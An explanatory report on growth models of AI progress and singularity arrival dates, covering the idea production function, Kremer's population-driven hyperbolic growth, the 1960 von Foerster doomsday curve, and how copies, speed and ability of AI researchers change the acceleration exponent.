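# Growth models of AI progress and the arrival date of a singularity

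## Growth rates, feedback and the meanings of an arrival date

A growth model of technological progress is an equation that relates the speed of progress to its inputs, usually researchers and existing knowledge. Economists use such equations to explain why incomes keep rising. Futurists, and lately people who study AI, use them to estimate when a singularity might arrive. If better technology leads to more or better research, progress contributes to further progress. Under some assumptions, this feedback makes the modeled level of technology go to infinity at a finite date, which is one of several things people call the singularity.

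People who calculate these dates disagree about whether progress is driven by the number of thinkers, by how good or fast they are, or by both. They may still agree about when progress becomes explosive, because in the simplest models the date depends only on how fast technology grows now and how strongly that growth feeds back on itself. In these models, a disagreement about causes affects the date only if it changes one of those two numbers.

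### Doublings that get shorter

A growth rate is the yearly increase of a quantity as a share of its present size. Dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives the approximate doubling time in years, so a quantity growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) uses the same rule in reverse to convert Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, into a growth rate of 35% a year. Growth is exponential if the rate stays constant, in which case every doubling takes the same amount of time.

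Feedback can change how long each doubling takes. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, gives a toy example in which a fixed amount of hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers' worth of ideas double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. The easy ideas are now gone, so the next doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. The doubling after that takes four and a half papers, which four researchers write in a little over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take only eight months in total (2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8).

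If ideas run out faster, so that successive doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress keeps slowing even though the number of researchers still doubles every round. The boundary between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Every doubling then takes two months, and growth is exponential.

### The idea production function

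Most of the models in this literature are versions of one equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology. In models of AI research it is usually software efficiency, the useful work done per unit of computing. dA/dt is the speed at which *A* rises. *L* is research labour, the number of human and artificial researchers. δ is a constant that converts their labour into progress, and it soon drops out of the analysis.

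The exponent λ on research labour represents the parallel penalty. If two laboratories find the same faster way to train a model in the same month, the second has added nothing. With λ = 1 there is no such waste, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. With λ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) illustrates the penalty with the old joke that nine women can't make a baby in a month.

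Fishing-out, β, measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as *A* rises. Moore's Law is the standard example. The doublings came at a steady pace for decades, but Jones reports that by the end of the period each one took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s. If β = 0, a given team can raise *A* by the same percentage every year. If β = 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of *A*, and above 1 even the absolute amount shrinks. Aghion, Jones and Jones, three economists who applied growth theory to AI, point out that fishing-out would also limit research done by machines. AI might remove the obstacles that come from the limits of human minds, but it would not increase the number of ideas there are to find.

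The equation comes from Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, but the record of the industrial countries did not support this. Jones fixed the problem by letting ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers only the last factor changes, and it falls, so growth slows down. Anything explosive has to come from *L*. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how recent work on AI supplies it. Once AI does all the research, the labour force is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Hold computing fixed, put *L* proportional to *A* into the equation, and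 everything collapses into

growth rate = k × A^s, with s = λ − β

where *k* is a constant. The acceleration exponent *s* is what remains of the tug-of-war between more labour and scarcer ideas. Other stories about who does the research arrive at the same form with other ingredients in *s*.

How much the exponent matters is easiest to see from a common start. The rows below all begin at 3% a year.

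| *s* | Growth rate once *A* has doubled | First three doublings (years) | Thousandfold gain after | Infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.1% | 28, 39, 55 | about 2,040 years | never |
| 0 | 3% | 23, 23, 23 | 230 years | never |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 20, 14, 10 | 65 years | 67 years |
| 1 | 6% | 17, 8, 4 | 33 years | 33 years |

A negative *s* means slowing growth, zero means exponential growth, and a positive *s* means hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Each doubling takes 2^(−s) times as long as the one before, so *s* is about 0.4 in Forethought's eight-month example and about −0.6 in its fizzle example.

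*s* is positive when λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is roughly the number of times that *A* doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is easier to estimate from data than *s*, and it determines whether there is an asymptote, but not when it arrives. For example, if λ/β is 1.4 and β is 1, then *s* is 0.4, and an economy or a technology growing at 3% a year reaches the asymptote in 83 years. If β is instead 0.25, *s* is only 0.1 and it takes 333 years.

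The same letter can mean different things in different papers, which matters when comparing their numbers. Ord writes *r* for the whole power of *A* in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + *s*, while Forethought writes *r* for a ratio of the λ/β kind. Both have their threshold at 1, so they are easy to confuse. Jones uses φ for 1 − β, while Aghion and his co-authors use it for *s*. From here on, this report uses *s* only for the power with which the growth rate changes and writes out λ/β, whatever the source calls it.

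### From a growth rate to a date

The time to infinity follows from a short argument. Take the reciprocal of the growth rate, which at 3% a year is 33.3 years. A 1% rise in *A* raises the growth rate by *s* percent, so the growth rate itself grows at *s* times its own level. Its reciprocal must then shrink by exactly *s* years every year, whatever the level of *A*. It starts at 33.3 years and loses *s* of them annually, and when it reaches zero the growth rate is infinite. Hence:

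time to the asymptote = 1 / (s × present growth rate)

With *s* = 1 and growth of 3%, the wait is 1/0.03, or about 33 years. With *s* = 0.5, it is about 67 years. Halving either the exponent or the growth rate doubles the wait. Neither δ nor the units of *A* appear in the calculation.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to AI software. It takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier work, which makes *s* 0.39. A λ above 1 means that researchers gain more from one another than they lose by duplication. With growth of 15.4% a month, the rate that corresponds to a doubling every 4.5 months, the asymptote is 16.65 months away. The paper offers this as an illustration and warns against reading it as a forecast. A rate that would double *A* in 4.5 months if it stayed constant will double it in 3.94 months here, because growth speeds up. If the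 first doubling takes 4.5 months instead, the asymptote is 19 months away. The two readings of "doubles every 4.5 months" therefore give dates more than two months apart, even with the same λ and β.

Ord derives the date with a more general method that works for any rule making the speed of progress depend on *A*. The time each small gain takes is the size of the gain divided by the speed at that level. If these times, added up from the present level to infinity, have a finite total, there is an asymptote. The total is always finite if the growth rate rises as a power of *A*. Ord's counterexample is a growth rate that rises with the logarithm of *A*. Growth then accelerates forever and eventually outpaces every exponential, but the total time is infinite, so *A* never becomes infinite at a finite date. A measured acceleration is therefore weaker evidence for an asymptote than it appears in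 power-law models, because inferring an asymptote from it requires assuming the shape of the curve far beyond the data.

### Several dates with one name

To interpret a predicted year for the singularity, a reader first needs to know which event is being predicted. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term in use, including accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. For growth models, it is enough to distinguish three dates.

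The *asymptote date*, given by the formula above, is the date when the model's curve goes to infinity. A *threshold date* is the date when the model reaches a stated finite level, such as a thousandfold gain in efficiency. The *automation date* is the date when AI can do all of AI research, or a stated share of it.

The gap between the asymptote and a threshold widens as feedback weakens, that is, as *s* falls. If growth starts at 3% and *s* = 1, the thousandfold gain comes twelve days before the asymptote, so it doesn't matter which of the two a forecaster means. With *s* = 0.5, it comes two years before. With *s* = 0.1, the thousandfold gain comes after 166 years and the asymptote after 333, so the same model gives two arrival dates more than 150 years apart.

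The automation date is different because it is usually when the feedback equation begins to apply. Forethought's eight months are counted from the moment when AI has taken over all the research. The growth rate in the formula is likewise the rate just after automation, which may be well above today's. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) works through an example with two stages. Human engineers improve AI at a constant rate, doubling it every 18 months, until it matches them. From then on AI does the engineering and *s* is 1. If AI starts at a hundredth of the human level, it catches up after about 10 years and the curve goes to infinity about 2 years later. The hundredth is a crude guess from processor speeds, and Kendiukhov treats the calculation as an illustration. Still, about ten of the twelve years pass before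 any feedback starts, so a forecaster could get *s* badly wrong without moving the final date by much. Kendiukhov calls the passing of human intelligence a "weak" singularity and infinity in finite time a "strong" one. In the terms used here, their dates are a threshold date and an asymptote date.

The economists Aghion and colleagues distinguish a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Their example of Type I is an economy that has automated the production of all goods while technology keeps improving at a steady pace. Automating the production of ideas as well can lead to Type II. They observe that writers who predict a singularity date differ on which type they mean, and they read Ray Kurzweil's 2045 as the start of a Type I regime. On that reading, 2045 is not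 the date of an asymptote and should not be compared with one. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* uses both types and adds two less extreme possibilities from standard growth models, a permanent but finite rise in the growth rate and a fall in it.

In some models, sustained acceleration and reaching infinity in finite time require the same conditions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as a sustained acceleration with computing and human labour held fixed. It also considers an alternative definition, in which *A* becomes infinite in finite time, and finds that the same inequality decides both in its model. This equivalence depends on the chosen equations, as Ord's logarithm shows.

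### What to do with the infinity

Hardly anyone who uses these models expects *A* to become infinite. Ord is not sure anyone in the field does, and Sandberg writes in the entry for "infinite progress" that few, if any, find it plausible.

Some growth theorists have rejected the equation because of the infinity. Sandberg describes one such argument, which holds that a believable history of knowledge must not reach infinity at a finite future date or start from zero at a finite past date. A positive *s* breaks the first rule and a negative *s* breaks the second, so *s* must be 0 and growth must be exponential. Sandberg replies that a highly simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. This seems right, because growth economists routinely use models with a negative *s*. Those models imply that knowledge began from nothing on a particular day, but no one discards them for it, because no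 one uses them that far back.

The same tolerance is routine with exponentials. A colony of bacteria grows exponentially until food or space runs short, so its full growth curve is S-shaped. Ord suggests that hyperbolic growth could likewise be the early part of a curve that later levels off. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the hyperbola might fit for only a short time but still cover an enormous range of capability. He also thinks the minimum time needed for each round of improvement may end the hyperbolic growth before it nears that ceiling.

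Even a distant limit on software can end acceleration early, though. When Forethought simulated progress after full automation, it replaced the infinity with a limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first system able to do all AI research. Its version of λ/β falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If the ratio starts at the report's median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Acceleration then ends after a gain of between tenfold and about 460-fold, and progress slows from there. The straight-line decline is a modelling choice, and Forethought says it could be too aggressive or too conservative. But in this case, a threshold date for a thousandfold gain calculated from the pure hyperbola would lie outside the range where the hyperbola holds.

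So an asymptote date is best read as a limit on the model. Some force that the equation leaves out must have taken over by then. Li and colleagues report that earlier work on AI reads the infinity this way, as the point where the model breaks down. The formula does not show how long before that date the model will break down, or whether an upheaval or a slowdown will follow. In the best-known case, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola in 1960 to two thousand years of world population and found its asymptote on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed without an upheaval and left the hyperbolic path around 1970, more than half a century before that date.

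## Progress that depends on the number of thinkers

The population curve that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted in 1960 comes from a family of growth models in which progress depends on the number of people thinking of ideas. Even though nobody in these models becomes cleverer or works faster, the curve can go to infinity if progress in turn increases the number of thinkers. Better technology did this for most of history by feeding more people, and AI might do it by running more copies of an artificial researcher.

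### From more people to faster growth

The argument has three premises:

1. Each person has some chance of making a useful discovery, and the chance is as good in a large population as in a small one.
2. A discovery helps everyone, however many people there are.
3. Better technology lets the same land feed more people, and population rises until it has absorbed the gain.

The claim that a discovery helps everyone rests on what economists call nonrivalry. A better plough takes no more work to invent for a million farmers than for a thousand. A population twice as large makes twice as many discoveries, and because each one helps everyone, technology improves at twice the percentage rate. Population keeps pace with technology, so it also grows twice as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

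Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this argument into equations. Everyone is a potential inventor, so research labour *L* is the whole population. The amount of land is fixed, and

output = A × L^α

where α is below 1 because extra hands on the same land add less and less. Output per person is therefore A × L^(α−1). Population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so income stays at that level and population has to follow technology:

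L = constant × A^(1/(1−α))

Kremer's generous estimate of 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land, is about a third, which makes *L* proportional to *A*³. Doubling the number of workers on the same land produces 59% more food even without better technology, so technology has to raise output by only a further 26% to feed twice as many people.

If *g* is the inventiveness of one person, technology grows at the rate g × L. Population grows three times as fast as technology, so

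growth rate of population = 3g × L

This is hyperbolic growth. The acceleration exponent *s* is 1 if the curve describes population and 3 if it describes technology, but both give the same singularity date. When population grows at 1.5% a year, technology grows at 0.5%, so the time left until the singularity is 1/(1 × 0.015) or 1/(3 × 0.005), both about 67 years.

One objection is that populous countries have often been poor and have invented little. Kremer answers that ideas spread between countries, so a country's wealth depends on the inventions it can use, not on those its own people made. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it could draw on the inventions of at least as many. He adds that poverty may make people less inventive. In that case a sudden baby boom, which makes everyone poorer, could reduce the total number of discoveries, but only if each person's chance of inventing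 something rises faster than the cube of income. This problem does not arise in the model over thousands of years, because population grew as technology improved and income stayed the same.

### The doomsday curve and what happened to it

Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, reached the same curve without starting from inventions. Most animals compete with one another for food, so crowding slows their population growth. The three engineers suggested that humans, because they can communicate, can act as one large coalition playing against nature, and that this coalition gets stronger as it grows. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises as some power of population and estimated that power from the data.

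The data were 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *N* is world population and *t* is the calendar year. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%. The exponent came out at 0.990, give or take 0.009, and an exponent of exactly 1 would make the growth rate proportional to population, as in Kremer's simple model. World population was thus roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left.

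The date falls 0.87 of the way through 2026, which is Friday 13 November. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and Kremer presumes that they named the day in jest. The stated margin of 5.5 years either way is also too narrow to take at face value, because it measures only the uncertainty in the date if the curve has the right shape. By Kremer's figures, world population grew at 1.8% a year in the 1950s, and putting that rate into the formula for the time to the asymptote gives a date of about 2009.

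Still, the engineers had some reason for confidence, because the forecast seemed to be settling on a date. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using the population evidence available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

The table compares the curve with Kremer's figures up to 1990 and with the United Nations estimate for 2024, which IBTimes UK reports.

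| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Curve's yearly growth over the next decade | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | | |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 (2024) | | |

Population growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, three years after the paper came out, and has never returned to that rate. But population was then ahead of the paper's curve, so the slowdown took decades to bring it below. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), says it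 fell below the curve around 1993. He also notes that the equation did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s.

The forecast roughly matched population counts for about thirty years, although the acceleration it assumed had stopped. The error was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which by the 1980s was well below what the curve required. At the start of 2025, the curve required growth of more than 50% a year.

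### The link that broke

The assumption that better technology leads to more people failed. Kremer explains how this could happen with a fuller version of the model, in which population takes time to respond. While technology improves slowly, population keeps up with it and income per person hardly changes. But technology improves at an increasing rate, and there is a limit to how fast population can grow. Technology eventually outpaces population, and income per person begins to rise substantially.

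Richer parents then have fewer children. Kremer cites several possible reasons, including more education and higher wages, which mean that parents give up more income when they spend time raising a child. Population growth slows while technology keeps improving. On this account, the feedback ended because it made people rich, not because of famine or crowding.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that population would leave the curve only if people deliberately cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level, so the rate has fallen by about as much as they prescribed. The curve had fitted two thousand years of data, and nothing in the data indicated that the link between population size and growth rate was about to break.

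### Whether more people made more discoveries

None of this counts against the argument's other claim, that more people make more discoveries. Kremer tested that claim against the long history of world population and against the histories of regions that had lost contact with one another.

The world population series begins with an estimated 125,000 people a million years ago and ends with 5.3 billion in 1990. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. Across the 37 periods in the series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. The fitted line passes close to zero growth at zero population, as the simple model requires. If technology had improved at a steady pace regardless of population, the line would have been flat.

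The early figures are partly guesswork, but random errors would tend to hide the pattern rather than create it, because an undercount in one period makes the population look small just before it seems to grow quickly. Kremer found the same relationship in three other sets of estimates.

A rival explanation is that technology drives its own growth and population follows. Kremer calculated that for technology alone to produce the observed population history, its growth rate would have to rise as the cube of its level. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but no such increase occurred. This relationship could have changed recently, but Kremer thinks it simpler to suppose that research needs people.

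The separated regions give more direct evidence. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, which nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

By 1500, the regions with more people had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, as well as bone tools, which they had once known how to make. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the four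 regions that still had people would fall into this order by chance once in 24 times, and all five would do so once in 120.

Kremer also used the model to predict how densely people would live in each region by 1500, after choosing *g* to match the Old World:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
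| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model roughly matches the stagnation of the two smallest regions, but the Americas had more than six times the predicted density. The model also requires a *g* roughly six times as large as the one that fits the world series. Kremer suggests several causes, including errors in the starting population and differences in land quality.

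This is decent evidence that the number of people mattered, but weak evidence of how much. The ranking had only a 1 in 24 chance of arising at random, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, more land also brings other advantages, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate, and these would produce the same ranking.

### One acceleration or several jumps

Even if larger populations did invent more, growth may not have followed a single smooth curve. If it has accelerated by one rule for ten thousand years, a forecaster can extend that rule to estimate a date. But if growth was roughly exponential for long stretches and jumped between them, *s* was about zero within each stretch, and the formula gives no date for the next jump.

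The economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output support both readings. AI Impacts starts from them in *Historical economic growth trends* and finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy and population. Hanson (1998) starts from the same estimates in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* but describes the history as three separate exponential modes, each with its own growth rate.

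Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, tests the smooth reading, which he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. It holds that the growth rate tended to rise with the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. Everyone agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's theory is distinctive in claiming that growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years, so Garfinkel thinks the test should focus on the centuries before industry.

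The evidence for those centuries is poor. Of Kremer's 37 periods, 16 begin in 1500 or later, and they include nearly all the fast growth. Garfinkel argues that a regression that includes them mostly confirms the undisputed fact that growth has risen. He also collected archaeologists' radiocarbon dates, which suggest that farming brought a distinct burst of growth in one region after another. He finds it hard to believe that a model that leaves out changes in institutions, culture and sources of energy could describe ten thousand years of growth.

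David Roodman, who had built a statistical model of the same history, replied that Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim. In much of the post, Garfinkel examined whether the growth rate had risen in proportion to output, which means *s* = 1. Any positive *s* leads to an asymptote, and Roodman's own estimate for world output since 10,000 BC was about 0.55. He also objected to comparing models by eye, because any curve fits the past if its errors can be anything. A fair test has to specify what random errors should look like and check that the actual errors match, and Kremer had at least made such checks.

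Both men made concessions. Garfinkel accepted that the important question is whether *s* is above zero. Roodman reported that his model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a one-in-ten chance of an economy as large as that of 1820. The economy's actual size in 1820 was therefore mildly surprising, in the direction a jump would produce, and Roodman said he was open to jumps.

They also agree more than one might expect about the future. Roodman notes that Hanson extended the pattern of jumps and arrived at a next growth mode in which the economy doubles within days or weeks. Because growth has already jumped twice, Garfinkel thinks another jump is more likely than not, though less likely than the smooth curve would imply. *A note on historical economic growth* describes the record's fit with acceleration as "reasonable (though ambiguous)", which seems about right. The dispute casts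 doubt on any date extrapolated from the long-run growth curve, but much less doubt on the claim that growth could speed up again.

### Copies instead of children

AI could restore the link that broke in the 20th century. Better farming once fed more inventors, and better software could run more of them. In the model that Ord sets out, research labour is the computing available for research, *C*, multiplied by software efficiency:

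L = C × A

Rising incomes broke the old loop by changing how many children people chose to have. The new loop, in which chips take the place of land, doesn't depend on those choices, so rising incomes don't break it in the same way.

How the three situations differ is easiest to see by asking how strongly research labour responds to technology. Suppose that *L* rises as the power ε of *A*. Putting this into the idea production function gives

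s = ελ − β

In Kremer's farming world, ε is 3. It drops to 0 if technology no longer affects the number of people. For AI running on a fixed amount of computing power, ε is 1, which again gives the condition that λ must be greater than β.

Kremer also roughly estimated the exponents. He assumed that technology now improves by 2% a year while population grows by 1%, combined this with the historical pattern, and got λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6.

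| Who does the research | Researchers after *A* doubles | *s* | With Kremer's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a fixed level of income | 8 times as many | 3λ − β | 3.0 |
| People whose number does not depend on technology | the same number | −β | −0.6 |
| AI on fixed computing | twice as many | λ − β | 0.6 |

The last column is only an illustration, since these exponents describe the technology of a whole economy and software may behave differently. But the table shows that the AI feedback is weaker than the farming one, in that each doubling of *A* adds fewer researchers. Ideas could therefore become harder to find at a rate that a farming society would have overcome but AI on fixed chips would not. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, *s* is 0.5 in the farming world and −0.5 for AI.

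More chips would speed up progress but could not turn a negative *s* into a positive one. The growth rate is proportional to computing, *C*, raised to the power λ. With λ = 0.5, a laboratory that quadruples its chips doubles the growth rate and halves the wait for an asymptote, if there is one. If the number of chips keeps growing, however, it can sustain growth even when *s* is negative, much as population growth does in the middle row of the table.

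Ord insists that this model describes an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. If efficiency rises a thousandfold, a laboratory that could run a thousand AI researchers can run a million, each exactly as able as the first thousand. Economists like to model a labour explosion because they can count copies, whereas there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

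Ord describes the labour explosion as "something of a lower bound" on what might happen. At any moment the AI researchers could work on making their successors more intelligent instead of cheaper to run. They would presumably do some of both, and the best mixture can't be slower than efficiency work alone, because that is one of the options.

That reasoning assumes that AI can already do all of the research and that a million copies are as useful as a million separate researchers. Copies of one system may well have the same ideas and blind spots, which would mean a larger parallel penalty than for human scientists, and so a lower λ. AI researchers also need computing for their experiments, which leaves fewer chips to run the researchers themselves. If either problem is serious, actual progress could fall below the supposed lower bound.

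Even without those problems, a growing number of AI researchers need not lead to a singularity. Ord's logarithmic case, in which progress accelerates forever without an asymptote, could arise if each researcher's contribution rose only with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Ord admits that even slight duplication of work or scarcity of ideas would prevent it.

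Time also limits AI progress, just as Kremer's hyperbola ended because population could grow only so fast. Software can be copied in moments, but a laboratory must first find an improvement and build it into a working system. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time and shows that if it can never fall below some minimum, the growth curve cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however much each round achieves.

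How much efficiency raises the number of researchers also depends on how the owners of the chips use the gains. A company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. It can also keep the same number and sell the spare computing to customers, or use it to run a larger model that needs more computing. In either case *L* rises less than the equation assumes, and ε falls below 1. Parents in rich countries similarly did not use the gains from technology to have more children.

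## Progress that depends on the quality of thinkers

A laboratory that wants faster progress can run better artificial researchers instead of more of them. Better researchers may be faster, so that each does more thinking in a month, or more able, so that each solves problems its predecessor would not have solved at any speed. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) similarly separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion and points out that either could happen without the other. Models of speed yield dates quite easily, but models of ability rarely do, partly because there is no agreed scale for measuring ability.

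### Faster thinkers

Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that computers now do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and the waits add up:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each wait uses up half of the time remaining before the end of year four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

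Ord and Chalmers both credit this argument to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, but his *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) describes a version in which the number of researchers grows. In this model, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. The community of the time halved the price every four years, so one twice as large would halve it every two. A fixed amount is spent each year on artificial scientists, whose price falls with that of computing. If a year's budget at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community, the number of scientists goes to infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought growth of at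 least a hundredfold within the 11 years was very likely.

The roboticist Hans Moravec put the feedback into speed itself. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that each equal addition to knowledge, *W*, multiplies computer speed, *V*, by the same factor, so that V = e^W. While people do the research at a steady pace, *W* rises steadily and *V* grows exponentially, as in Moore's Law. Once computers do it, *W* rises at a rate proportional to *V*, and the solution is

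V = 1/(1 − t)

If Moore's Law doubles speed every two years, the unit of time is about 2.9 years, so speed goes to infinity after 2.9 years instead of four. The times differ because researchers in the four-year version wait for a complete doubling before they get faster chips, whereas in Moravec's equations every small gain speeds them up at once.

Speed doesn't have to double with each generation for the total wait to be finite. According to Ord, Moravec first noticed that a quadratic speed-up is enough. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, the waits are 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. A linear speed-up is too slow, because the waits are then 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, and their total grows without limit. The third and fourth waits together come to more than a year, and so do the next four, the next eight and the next sixteen.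 Moravec eventually found that the borderline lies where the *n*th generation is faster than the first by a factor of slightly more than n × log n × log log n, continued with ever more nested logarithms. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) then showed that a power law needs very little feedback to reach a singularity. With *s* = 0.1 instead of 1, the curve still goes to infinity, but it takes ten times as long.

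In a 1999 mailing-list exchange headed "Re: Hans Moravec", Hal Finney objected that knowledge would not keep growing in proportion to computing power. Returns would diminish (fishing-out), and people would find it hard to coordinate ever more computers (the parallel penalty). Neither would do much to hold back an explosion that comes from speed alone. If the number of researchers stays the same, coordinating them gets no harder. As for fishing-out, research effort under Moore's Law rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more work than the one before. At that rate, each wait is 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the total rises from 4 years to 4.7.

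Factories are a more serious obstacle, because even a researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast has to wait for them to make new chips. Ord notes practical limits on how quickly manufacturers can produce a new generation of chips, especially by a novel method.

### Ten times the speed or ten times the copies

If a laboratory could have either ten times as many researchers or the same researchers at ten times the speed, it should usually choose speed. A team that runs ten times as fast does ten months of work in one. Its members duplicate one another's work exactly as much as before, since only the calendar has changed. Ten times as many researchers, by contrast, start their work side by side and cannot build on results that do not exist yet. In the idea production function, speed *v* therefore multiplies progress directly, while the number of researchers still carries the exponent λ:

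growth rate = δ v L^λ A^(−β)

| λ | Progress with ten times the copies | Progress with ten times the speed | Copies that match ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times as many |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times | 27 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times as many |

The two options are equal when λ is 1. With the λ of 1.40 that Li and colleagues use, copies would be better, because ten times as many researchers would make 25 times as much progress.

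The choice between more copies and faster ones can also decide whether there is an asymptote. If every gain in efficiency goes into more copies, *s* is λ − β. If it all goes into speed, *v* rises in proportion to *A* while *L* stays fixed, and *s* is 1 − β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, *s* is −0.3 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so the same laboratory on the same chips would have slowing growth with more copies and hyperbolic growth with faster ones.

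This assumes that everything the researchers depend on speeds up with them. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, applies an arithmetic rule from Aghion and colleagues to the case where it doesn't. If nine-tenths of the time a process takes can be cut to almost nothing and the last tenth cannot be shortened, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. For example, an AI researcher that has to wait a month for the result of an experiment gains very little from planning it in a second.

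### More able thinkers

The idea that capable machines would build even more capable ones comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones.

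Chalmers turns this into a formal argument. In condensed form it has three premises:

1. People will build a machine more intelligent than its builders.
2. Every machine in the series will create a successor that is more intelligent by at least as large a step, unless something stops it from using its abilities.
3. Enough of these steps add up to superintelligence, meaning a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

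Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that people will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can extend. If machine learning produces a system as intelligent as a person, then a better learning algorithm or more training should produce a more intelligent one. By contrast, a perfect simulation of a human brain would be only as intelligent as that human, and simulating the brain in finer detail would not improve it.

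Premise 3 holds if each generation multiplies intelligence by a fixed ratio. With gains of 10% per generation, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gains can shrink, there may be a ceiling. For example, if they start at 10% and halve each generation, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

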